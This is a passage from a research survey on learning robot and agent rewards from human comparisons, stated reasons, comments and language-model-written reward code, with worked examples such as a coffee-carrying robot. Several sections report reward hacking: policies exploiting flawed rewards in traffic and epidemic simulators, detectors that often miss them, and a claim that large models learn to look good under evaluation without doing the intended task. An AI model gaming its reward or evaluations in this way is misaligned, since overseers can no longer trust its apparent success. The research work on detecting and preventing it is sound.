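L = L_comparisons − α₊ · (reward in good stretches) + α₋ · (reward in bad stretches),

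where the two α values set how much the explanations count, and earlier steps within a stretch count for less.

The fixed list has no feature for walls, so the participant's mention of a wall adds nothing. The participant also doesn't say when the robot behaved well, so the program has to guess that they meant the most extreme moment. Complaints are harder to match to a moment. Someone may choose clip B because the robot in clip A came too close to people, but the program searches only the preferred clip, so it could mark the closest approach in clip B as bad. Even the same phrase can lead the program to mark different stretches of a clip, depending on how GPT-4 codes it. In another example, GPT-4 coded "moved at a slower pace" as "speed, negative, high", which penalises the fastest moment instead of rewarding the slowest.

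Holk and colleagues recruited participants online and kept 40. Each person compared 20 pairs of clips of a simulated robot moving past three people towards a star, and half of the participants could also explain their choices. This gave 400 choices per group. The trained robot's reward settled just above 0.8 with explanations, compared with about 0.6 without them. In two simulated control tasks, explanations also made learning faster with half as many comparisons. That test was easier because the simulated explanations named the main quantity in each task, such as forward speed for a running cheetah.

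### Comments that label states

In *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), a person watches one trajectory and writes a comment, and a language model turns the comment into labels on individual states. The method uses no feature list or comparison. In the main experiment, an agent had to find a hidden ten-step path through a grid of squares containing furniture. The 26 participants could see the path.

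GPT-4o first separates the parts of a comment that judge what the agent did from the parts that suggest something new, as in one that began, "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock". It then labels the relevant squares 1 for good or 0 for bad. The agent estimates the chance that each square lies on the path, starting at 0.5. One good label raises the estimate to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.83, while a single bad label lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent then takes the route with the highest total and receives another comment.

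A comment can cover squares that the agent has never visited. After one comment, the number of steps off the path fell by 42%, more than when the agent received the true label of every square it had visited. After four comments, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of runs, compared with 25.0% after four rounds of true labels and none after four rounds of comparisons.

These results depended on giving participants writing instructions. Without them, no run ended in a perfect path, because participants wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star" and GPT-4o had no information about where the path or the star was. The instructions asked people to name steps and places, and not to mention the hidden path or compare the current attempt with earlier ones.

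Participants were describing a route they could see, which is easier than working out what they want. The grid version also learns nothing general about clocks, so if someone moved the clock, the good label would stay on the old square.

In two further tasks, a neural network learned both the reward and its features from the labels. One task was to make an orange X on the front of a Rubik's cube. An agent rewarded for the number of correct orange squares got stuck with three of the five in place, but ten comments were enough to produce the full pattern. A comment can address whatever is currently wrong, such as a red corner that should be orange.

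### Reasons as directions

Another approach represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in one learned space. Yang and colleagues began with pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. They trained the space so that the vector from the first trajectory to the second points in the same direction as the sentence's vector. The sentences describe differences rather than preferences, so "move faster" can describe a pair even if nobody wants the robot to go faster.

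A user then watches a single trajectory and says, for example, "move farther from the stove". Adding the sentence's vector to the trajectory's gives the vector of an imaginary, improved trajectory, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as preferred to the original. Yang and colleagues also assume that the improved trajectory is preferred to those that other sentences the person could have said would have produced, so a remark about the stove implies that the stove matters more than, say, speed.

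Ten people used this method and ordinary comparisons to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. The language method scored 23.9% higher on average in their survey and took 11.3% less time per question, including typing. But eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. The language method can't handle remarks about objects absent from its training data.

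*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses a stated reason to decide which differences between two trajectories may explain a choice. It splits each trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder. Suppose the reason is "the cube is larger", and the preferred trajectory leads by 2 points of reward along that direction and by 4 points on everything else. An ordinary reward model would be trained only on the total lead of 6. ReCouPLe requires the 2 points to explain the choice alone and, in its stricter version, adds a penalty of 4² = 16 for the rest, which pushes the 4-point lead towards zero. A looser version only requires the lead along the reason's direction to be larger than the lead on everything else.

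In their tests, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks, such as picking up, and always blue in others, such as placing. The researchers then swapped the colours. After training on picking up and placing, a model that learned from comparisons alone ranked 60% of the swapped picking-up pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the stricter version of ReCouPLe. When the models worked from camera images and trained on picking up and pushing, the figures for picking up were 17% and 71%. The comparison-only model scored far below chance because it was still choosing the red cube.

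The network can't learn what size looks like from the reason alone. If it trained on just one task, it could satisfy ReCouPLe by storing colour along the "larger" direction. Training on the same reason in tasks where the colours are reversed probably prevents this. That fits the image results, where the score on picking up rose to 96% with four tasks. In daily life, a person's reasons may not recur in settings that differ in this way.

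Reasons were still useful when attached to only a quarter of the comparisons, giving 78% on the picking-up task in the experiment without images. But a program wrote every reason, and in the cube tasks the reasons were always correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

### Reasons from a list

People can also choose reasons from a fixed list. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people mark which hand-designed features are relevant and then say which of two examples is better on each. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out that this needs a list of features, which a robot working from images doesn't have. They built a version for learned vectors as a baseline, and it barely helped with the swapped colours, scoring 62% on picking up.

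Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use preset reasons, and no language model, for a simulated off-road vehicle. A person compares two clips and ticks reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" for the preferred one. A small neural network takes in features the researchers chose in advance, including progress towards the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle. It has one output for the reward and another that predicts the ticked reasons. Both outputs share a hidden layer, so learning to predict the reasons also changes the quantities from which the network computes the reward.

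The training data came from 350 comparisons. The researchers also tested a smoothing term, which penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward and uses no human reasons. They then added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward. With a weight of 0.2 on the learned part, the results were:

| Reward model trained on | Runs that reached the goal safely | Preference rate among three blinded judges |
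|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons made a big difference to the judges' ratings, but smoothing made a bigger one. Adding reasons to smoothing lowered the success rate but kept the vehicle slightly further from obstacles. With a weight of 0.1, the full method reached the goal a little more often than smoothing alone (78.3% against 75.0%), and the judges rated the two about the same. The experiment is small, but most of the benefit seems to be available without asking people for reasons.

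This may be because predicting "safe clearance" encourages the shared layer to represent clearance, but doesn't determine whether the reward output uses it or whether more clearance raises or lowers the reward. PREDILECT and ReCouPLe instead apply the reason directly to the reward.

### Reward code from a remark

In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues), a person watches a trained robot and says whatever they want changed, and language models write a new reward function, including the features, the weights and the test for success. The person can change the task completely with each remark, unlike in Eureka, where the goal stays the same throughout the search.

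For example, one person had asked for the robot to start further back and then said, "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o uses the earlier requests and images of the last attempt to infer that "it" is the ball, "the center" is the middle of the target, and the robot should still start further back. A second call to GPT-4o plans the behaviour in stages. Another model, o1-mini, turns the plan into code and checks it against a list of common mistakes in reward design. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each of several versions of the code, and the person picks a favourite.

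Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 116 requests in five simulated settings, given in sequences of two to four. People were more satisfied than before after 86% of the requests. The trained policies succeeded in 87% of attempts on average, but the generated code defines success, so a policy can count as successful without doing what the person asked.

To separate the possible failures, the researchers scored three things: whether the person was happier with the robot, whether experts thought the code matched the request, and whether reinforcement learning could train a successful policy on it. The three scores often didn't match. When a request had unusual wording, the system sometimes ignored most of it and returned the previous reward function with small edits. Policies trained successfully on that reward, but the robot didn't do what the person wanted. Leaving out the step that interprets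 the remark made these small edits more common, which raised the success rate and lowered satisfaction.

The opposite happened when someone asked the robot to push a ball across the table to a spot next to a bin instead of lifting it. The person preferred a robot that gave the ball a gentle, ineffective push, with a success rate of 0. The robots with high success rates all picked the ball up. The reward code set an exact target point that was hard to reach by pushing, and its bonus for reaching that point was larger than its penalty for opening the gripper. The person cared more about the push than the position, but hadn't said so.

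Only 66% of the policies that people chose had the highest success rate among the options, so choosing automatically by success rate would often have selected a different policy. ROSETTA did much better than Eureka and Text2Reward when people changed the task, and about the same when they corrected a mistake. Eureka and Text2Reward normally improve a reward over several rounds, but they had only one in this comparison.

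### Problems with stated reasons

People rarely have only one reason for a preference. Torne and colleagues let annotators compare videos of robots serving toast on as many qualities as they liked, and collected more than 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, about five per pair. The annotators used 41 different labels. A method that asks for a single sentence probably misses most of these reasons. In PREDILECT, people who had a preference explained it only 61% of the time.

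Missing reasons do the most harm when a method assumes that people don't care about anything they leave out. If someone says they prefer a route because it avoids the laptop, but doesn't mention that they also like how smooth it was, the strict version of ReCouPLe learns to score the two routes as equal on smoothness. ReCouPLe's results are consistent with this problem. In an experiment with several possible reasons and misleading background colours, the looser version was right on 79% and 90% of new pairs in two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version.

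*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) treats unstated preferences more carefully. If a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the choice alone could suggest a taste for expensive flights. The paper's model infers from the wording that the airline matters more, but leaves the customer's price preference uncertain. The model assumes that speakers try both to get the right flight and to describe what they want.

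People may also make up a reason after they have chosen. This could have happened in PREDILECT, where participants chose first and then explained their choice with the preferred video still on the screen. They may have looked for something good in that video rather than remembering why they picked it. None of these experiments tested whether the stated reason caused the choice. Researchers could test this by showing the same person new pairs in which the stated reason favours one clip and other features favour the other. If someone says they care about distance but keeps choosing the faster robot that passes closer, their explanation should get less weight.

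The language model can also add things that the person didn't say. Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's readings with those of a human labeller and found that 11.5% of the features it reported were absent from the person's sentence. Most of these matched the general goal in the prompt, which makes them plausible and hard to spot. GPT-4 made the most mistakes about speed, and they suggest this is because a robot reaches its goal sooner by going fast but makes people more comfortable by going slowly. Someone who wants an unusually slow robot is therefore more likely to be misread, even though they have the most need to explain.

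Better models should reduce this kind of error. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two newer models, the agent's error fell by a further 23% and 30%. But even a better model can't recover a reason that the person left out or never had.

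## Why learned weights cannot make up for a missing feature

In most of these methods, a person's comparisons change the weights on a list of reward features. If the list lacks something the person cares about, more comparisons don't help, as the coffee robot example shows.

### Two trips with the same reward

Suppose the robot's reward has three features: metres travelled, seconds near the laptop and total seconds taken, with penalties of p, q and r per unit. The robot carries a full cup along the same route three times.

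| Trip | Metres | Seconds near laptop | Seconds taken | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 | 1 | 10 | Level |
| Tilted | 5 | 1 | 10 | Tilted |
| Tilted and quick | 5 | 1 | 8 | Tilted |

The level trip and the slower tilted trip both have a reward of −5p − q − 10r. Their difference is zero for every choice of p, q and r, so the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(level preferred to tilted) = 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 0.5.

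Each answer therefore adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.693, to the loss. If a thousand people all prefer the level cup, the average loss is still 0.693. Training on these answers doesn't change the weights either, because no change to them would lower the loss. With a fourth feature for seconds spent tilted and a penalty of 0.3 per second, the level trip's reward would be higher by 3. The predicted probability that a person prefers it would be 95%, and the loss would be 0.049.

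Any formula that computes the reward from these three totals, whether a weighted sum or a large neural network, gives both trips the same reward. EARS would not ask a person about these two trips, and if it did, the person would see two identical lists of totals with nothing about the cup.

### When tilting saves time

A tie gives the robot no reason to prefer a level cup or a tilted one. But keeping the cup level restricts how the arm can move, and dropping that restriction usually gains something. In the third trip, the arm lets the cup lean and arrives two seconds sooner. Its reward is −5p − q − 8r, which is 2r higher than the level trip's. The third trip therefore scores higher for any positive r, however little the person cares about time. If leaning further saves another half second, training will favour that too.

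After the coffee spills, the owner says that the level trip was better. This comparison does change a weight, but the wrong one. The level trip's lead is −2r, which is positive only if r is negative. The loss is 0.693 at r = 0 and 0.127 at r = −1. With r = −1, the learned reward gives the robot one point for every extra second. It ranks every pair of this kind correctly, so its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on them is 1. A policy trained on it will take longer than necessary and may never arrive, and the reward still gives it no incentive to keep the cup level. This is causal confusion, but removing the misleading input would not fix it here, because the right input, whether the cup stays level, isn't available.

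More varied comparisons can also hide the problem. Suppose that half of the pairs are like this one, and in the other half both cups are level and the person prefers the one that arrives two seconds sooner. One half of the answers pushes r down and the other half pushes it up by the same amount, so the best fit is r = 0, with an average loss of 0.693. The person cares about both time and tilt, but the fitted reward implies that they don't care about time and often contradict themselves.

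### What an incomplete objective can cost

The robot tilted the cup because keeping it level used up time, which the reward did measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about trades of this kind. Their model has four parts:

- The world has L attributes that a person values, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some. Once they run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.
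- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually until the objective is as high as it can go.

They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

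This isn't always bad, since the person might gladly give up a little of something minor. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity. This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, the person ends up below any chosen level of utility, including the one they started with, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. The first condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objective can be optimised for ever without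 such a loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers want to maximize the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources, it may reach 5 on all four, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But it continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes they tried as the objective. The loss in this example is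 limited because pushing an attribute below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires attributes that can keep falling.

The coffee robot doesn't necessarily meet these conditions. If it could hold the cup level without losing any time, it would gain nothing by tilting it. The harm from a spilt coffee is also limited. But the cup started out full on the counter, and a wet floor or a ruined laptop is clearly worse than that.

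Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider ways out, each of which depends on a further assumption.

| Change to the model | Guarantee | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves every omitted attribute as it was | Any gain on the objective is a real gain | The robot can avoid affecting a large, unknown set of things |
| The person can replace the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals | None, unless the person switches it off at once | Only that the person can intervene |
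| The same, with a robot that doesn't waste resources | The person gains in every interval until the most important attributes matter equally | The person puts the attributes that currently matter most in the objective, and the robot works slowly enough between updates |
| The robot leaves omitted attributes alone and the person keeps updating the objective | The best possible state | The assumptions behind both methods |

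The second row is so weak because a robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the objective before the person can react.

The recommender example shows how updating the objective works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, which in this example is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6, compared with 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to begin with the first two. Once revenue and engagement pass 5, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity, and the designers should switch the objective to them. To do this, they need to notice the change while the loss is still small, and they need to be able to measure well-being, which was the original difficulty.

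Updates to a home robot's reward have to change what the reward measures. Another round of comparisons that only adjusts the weights p, q and r won't protect the cup any better. ALGAE and FLEX come closer to what the model requires because each round can add a feature, but the owner still has to see the cup tilt before it spills.

### Sudden failures as training gets stronger

The theorem concerns a robot that optimises completely, and real policies don't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as policies optimise more strongly. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulators, covering highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies of very different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. In some tests they varied training length or the precision of the agent's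 actions or observations instead of policy size.

One of the nine flawed rewards clearly lacks a feature. In the epidemic simulation, the true reward counts public health, the economy and political cost, but the flawed one leaves out political cost. Larger policies learned to impose restrictions earlier than smaller ones did. This scored well on the flawed reward because it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues regard as politically costly. The smaller policies did better on the true reward only because they hadn't found this strategy.

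In a traffic task, the flawed reward measured average speed instead of average commuting time. Small policies merged their cars onto the highway and slowed the other traffic a little. Policies above a certain size stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt drops phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from weaker policies would not have predicted them. Only one of the four rewards that had the right quantities but the wrong weights led to misaligned behaviour, compared with four of the five that measured different quantities or only part of the road network. Nine examples chosen by the researchers can't establish a general rate, but the pattern fits the coffee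 case.

Pan and colleagues compared flawed and true rewards over 30 runs per policy and found a strong positive correlation in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. A high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

They also tried to catch the bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had checked. They scored each detector on how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, where guessing gives 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. On the epidemic task, the scores ran from 45% to 88%, depending on how the detector measured the difference between the two policies' actions.

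Today's policies are far larger, and their failures can be less visible. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large general-purpose models that hack their rewards learn to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers wanted, and they rarely appear to fail the task completely.

### Noticing that no weights fit

A robot may be able to tell from a person's behaviour that its feature list is inadequate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use the maximum-entropy formula with an added factor β, exp(βR(τ)), for how closely the person's behaviour follows the reward. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, keeping the overall size of the weights at 1 so that a larger β can't be mistaken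 for larger weights. The estimate of β is high for weights that explain a demonstration well, so if it is low for every set of weights, the person probably cares about something that isn't on the list.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance, and β was low for every set of weights.

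The method failed for some demonstrations when the person started from a different position. Some people's paths away from their bodies now also led away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence was low again, though the laptop was still the leading explanation. The comparisons about tilt behave similarly. With the mixed answers, nothing fits and the average loss stays at 0.693, which is a warning. When speed can explain every answer, the loss falls to 0.127 and there is no warning.

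β can also be low when no feature is missing. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path dropped straight to the tabletop and then moved along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration gave a low β even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move.

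A faster version handles people pushing the arm while it is working. A program computes the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features as much as the actual push did. If the person pushed down to bring the cup closer to the table, the two pushes are similar and the robot learns from the actual one. If the person turned the cup upright, its height may also have shifted slightly, but a gentler push would have shifted it as much, so the robot mostly ignores the correction. A robot without this check changed the weight it gave to distance from the table after people tried to level the cup, and its movements began to oscillate.

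In a study with 12 other people, the check brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning. They did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task, understandably, since ignoring a push doesn't level the cup. A person or a language model still has to supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask when it lacks the feature, in tasks that people and robots do together.

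Long feature lists make the check less able to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues point out that with a more flexible set of possible rewards, some combination of weights will usually explain any single input, so it takes many varied inputs to show that no weights explain them all. A language model that proposes twenty features for the coffee robot is more likely to include tilt than one that proposes three. But if it misses a feature, one of the twenty is more likely to account for the person's behaviour by accident.

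### Caution in situations nobody tested

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, look at the problem from the designer's side. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those. The paper therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended, instead of as the definition of it. Formally,

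P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended reward earned in the test environment by a robot that follows the written reward).

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt instead of grass. The test ground has no lava, so the engineer never thinks of it. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour in testing, so the robot should treat both as equally plausible. If it then meets lava, it is uncertain whether crossing is penalised, and a cautious planner goes round.

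Suppose the coffee robot's engineers set penalties of 1 per metre, 0.8 per second near the laptop and 0.2 per second taken. They tested it only with a gripper that holds cups level, and the owner later fits one that can turn. The quick trip with the cup tilted then scores −7.4 and the level trip −7.8, so a robot that takes the reward literally tilts the cup. But an extra penalty of 0.5 per tilted second would have made no difference in any of the tests, and with it the tilted trip scores −11.4. If the robot judges each trip by the worst reward that is still plausible, it keeps the cup level.

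The same reasoning helps when two signals that always agreed in testing later disagree. In one experiment, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. One robot followed the written reward literally and went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach substantially outperformed literal use of the written reward in these small grid worlds.

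This does not fully remove the need for the feature, because the robot still needs some reading that changes when the cup tilts. Without one, the new trip will look just like the old ones. In two of the four experimental conditions, the robot had an explicit indicator for lava. In the other two, it had only raw readings, which were enough because they were different for lava.

The approach also protects only against what was absent from testing. If the gripper could already turn during the tests and the engineers overlooked a tilted cup, the robot treats the tilted trips as evidence of what they wanted. The approach can also make a robot too cautious. For example, a robot that has only carried mugs might avoid a safe paper cup.

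A reward written by a language model is good evidence about a test environment only if someone ran it there and was satisfied with the result. Eureka trains policies on its candidate rewards and selects among them, though by a fitness score. EARS produces its reward without running the simulator, so there is no tested environment to infer anything from.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening the updates to a policy wherever the reward is likely to overstate the true objective. Those places are hard to find. A common signal is disagreement among several learned reward functions, but if they all use the same three coffee features, they will all agree that the level and tilted trips are tied.

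### Adding a learned correction to the written reward

The features can also stay as they are if something else can measure what they miss. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a small neural network to a reward function that someone has already written:

total reward = written reward + correction(state, action, written reward).

The written part, or prior, can come from an engineer, demonstrations or GPT-5, and it stays fixed during training. The correction learns from comparisons using the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but it takes the robot's full state as input instead of the feature totals. If the state includes the angle of the cup, the correction can learn to subtract 0.1 for each tilted second. Over ten seconds of tilt, that gives the level trip a lead of 1, which raises the predicted preference for it from 50% to 73% and lowers the loss from 0.693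 to 0.313.

Most of the experiments use simulated tasks in which a program answers the comparisons according to a hidden reward. The tests closest to a missing feature use deliberately incomplete priors. On two tasks with a robot arm, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. Adding the correction raised success to 100%, even when the prior measured only the distance between hand and object. For a simulated walking robot, the hand-written prior had no term for forward movement and only penalised leaning over. The correction had to learn forward movement from 500 comparisons, and the prior and correction together still did better than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

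The correction can even compensate for a reversed prior. When Cao and colleagues flipped the sign of a useful prior, the policy still reached 100% success. The network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour.

A reasonable prior also makes learning less sensitive to bad answers. The table shows success rates on the button task.

| Answers | Comparisons alone | With an engineer's prior | With GPT-5's prior |
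|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| 10% wrong | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| 15% wrong | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |

The first row uses a different comparison method and a shorter training run than the other two, so the rows aren't directly comparable. When 15% of the answers are wrong, about half of the runs fail even with a prior, so the correction depends on mostly accurate feedback.

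After 800,000 training steps in simulation, policies trained with an engineer's prior picked up a cube and carried it to a goal in 95% of attempts on a physical arm, while PEBBLE's policies never succeeded. The advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as pushing the cube, where the success rates were 95% and 90%. Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers answer 400 comparisons about opening a window. The version with a prior again learned faster, although the volunteers could see each clip's total reward.

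The correction is limited to 1 point per step in either direction, which keeps the written reward dominant where there is little feedback. A written term much larger than 1 point could outweigh any correction, so Cao and colleagues scale down priors whose values vary widely.

The method brings back the problems that feature lists were meant to avoid. The button task normally uses 5,000 comparisons, although 500 with a good prior still gave success rates of at least 85%. The network can learn to respond to speed instead of tilt, as the weights did, unless some comparisons separate the two. It can't learn about anything that the robot's state doesn't include, such as whether the cup has a lid. And because the correction is a network and not a line of code, the owner can't look up how much it penalises a tilted cup, or check that it is penalising tilt.

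## Errors in reward terms that language models write, and how they are caught

When a reward term is written as code, people can check it for mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and it gets no reward until it reaches the goal. An untrained agent rarely does this by chance. After 3,000 episodes on an 8-by-8 grid, agents without extra rewards reached the goal 2.3% of the time. Haiku therefore wrote rewards for the intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping.

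Two kinds of mistake kept coming up. One is reward flooding, where the code pays a bonus so often that the agent collects it and ignores the task. One of Haiku's functions paid for every step forward:

```
if action == FORWARD:
    reward += 0.02
```

The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. Suppose an episode can last 300 steps and the goal pays 1 point. Circling for the whole episode earns 6 points, while walking to the goal in 40 steps earns 1.8 and ends the payments. The usual repair is to pay for a milestone once:

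```
if carrying_key and not key_paid:
    reward += 0.2
    key_paid = True
```

The other common mistake is misreading the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions from 0 to 6, and 0 means "turn left". A model that takes the numbers for compass directions might write this:

```
if action == 0:        # intended meaning: "moved right"
    reward += 0.05     # actual meaning: "turned left"
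```

Reward code written by a language model can run without an error and still reward the agent for spinning on the spot. Some functions also read fields that the environment doesn't provide. This can fail silently too, because a lookup such as `info.get("distance_to_goal", 0)` returns 0 at every step if the field doesn't exist.

Misreadings of this kind are easy to prevent with a more detailed prompt. Haiku made them when the prompt described the interface briefly. When Wang and colleagues listed every action and field, all the functions passed an automatic check for invalid action numbers and undocumented fields. But the check can't detect a valid number used for the wrong action.

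The table shows agents' success rates on four of the tasks. The agent has to get past lava in LavaGap, find its way between rooms in FourRooms, and search along a corridor in KeyCorridor.

| Task | No added reward | Haiku's first attempt | After repair | Human-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
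| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

On LavaGap, agents often succeeded without bonuses, and Haiku's bonuses made their performance much worse. On FourRooms, the human-written bonuses did even more harm than Haiku's. Bonuses helped most where the agent would otherwise almost never reach the goal.

### Repairing a reward from training results

The repairs in the table came from a loop that resembles debugging:

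1. Haiku writes a reward function, and a program checks that it runs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on it for 500 episodes.
3. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, a program looks at the average reward per episode and the success rate. A reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the bonuses are too weak.
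5. Haiku receives its code, the two numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and rewrites the function.

After up to three rounds, a new policy trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes. In one DoorKey run, the first function gave a reward of 0.01 for every step holding the key, and 29% of the short trial's episodes succeeded. The next two versions reached 67% and 78%. The last one removed the per-step reward, added a penalty for getting stuck, and produced a policy that succeeded 99% of the time.

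Control experiments suggest that most of the method's benefit comes from telling the model about common mistakes, which can be done in the prompt before any training. When Haiku received only the two numbers and a request to do better, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list of common mistakes, still without warnings, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%, and the remaining gap to the full method was within the noise.

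Wang and colleagues tested this by giving three models the list and the full interface description from the start.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
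| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. But for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, only four of the ten runs changed, and all four improved. With four changed runs, the test can't give a p-value below 0.125, or 0.75 after the correction, so no improvement in those runs could have been significant. The experiment leaves open whether repair helps a well-informed model.

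A simple search without warnings did at least as well as the loop with warnings. Haiku wrote two reward functions, kept the better one and revised it twice, using the same number of model calls and training episodes as the loop. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for the loop, though these differences were also within the noise.

### Why the warnings misfire

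The hacking rule flags a high reward with few successes as a sign that something is wrong. But a policy that is halfway through learning looks the same. In the DoorKey run above, one revision raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 each. An agent that could open the door but hadn't yet found the goal would earn at least 1 point and trigger the warning. In a test with three runs per version, removing this rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

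The rule failed completely on locomotion tasks. Wang and colleagues tried the loop on the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. These tasks have no success criterion, only a score for moving forward, so the recorded success rate was always 0 while the total reward was around 2,000. The program therefore warned about reward hacking in every round, and Haiku kept removing terms that had been working. On Hopper, the resulting policies scored 525, while policies trained on the simulator's own reward for the same number of episodes scored 882.

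They then replaced the rule with one that compares the average reward in the two halves of the trial and warns if the average fell by more than a tenth or barely changed. The false alarms stopped, but the rewards did not reliably improve. Unlike Eureka's component reports, neither rule shows which term is at fault.

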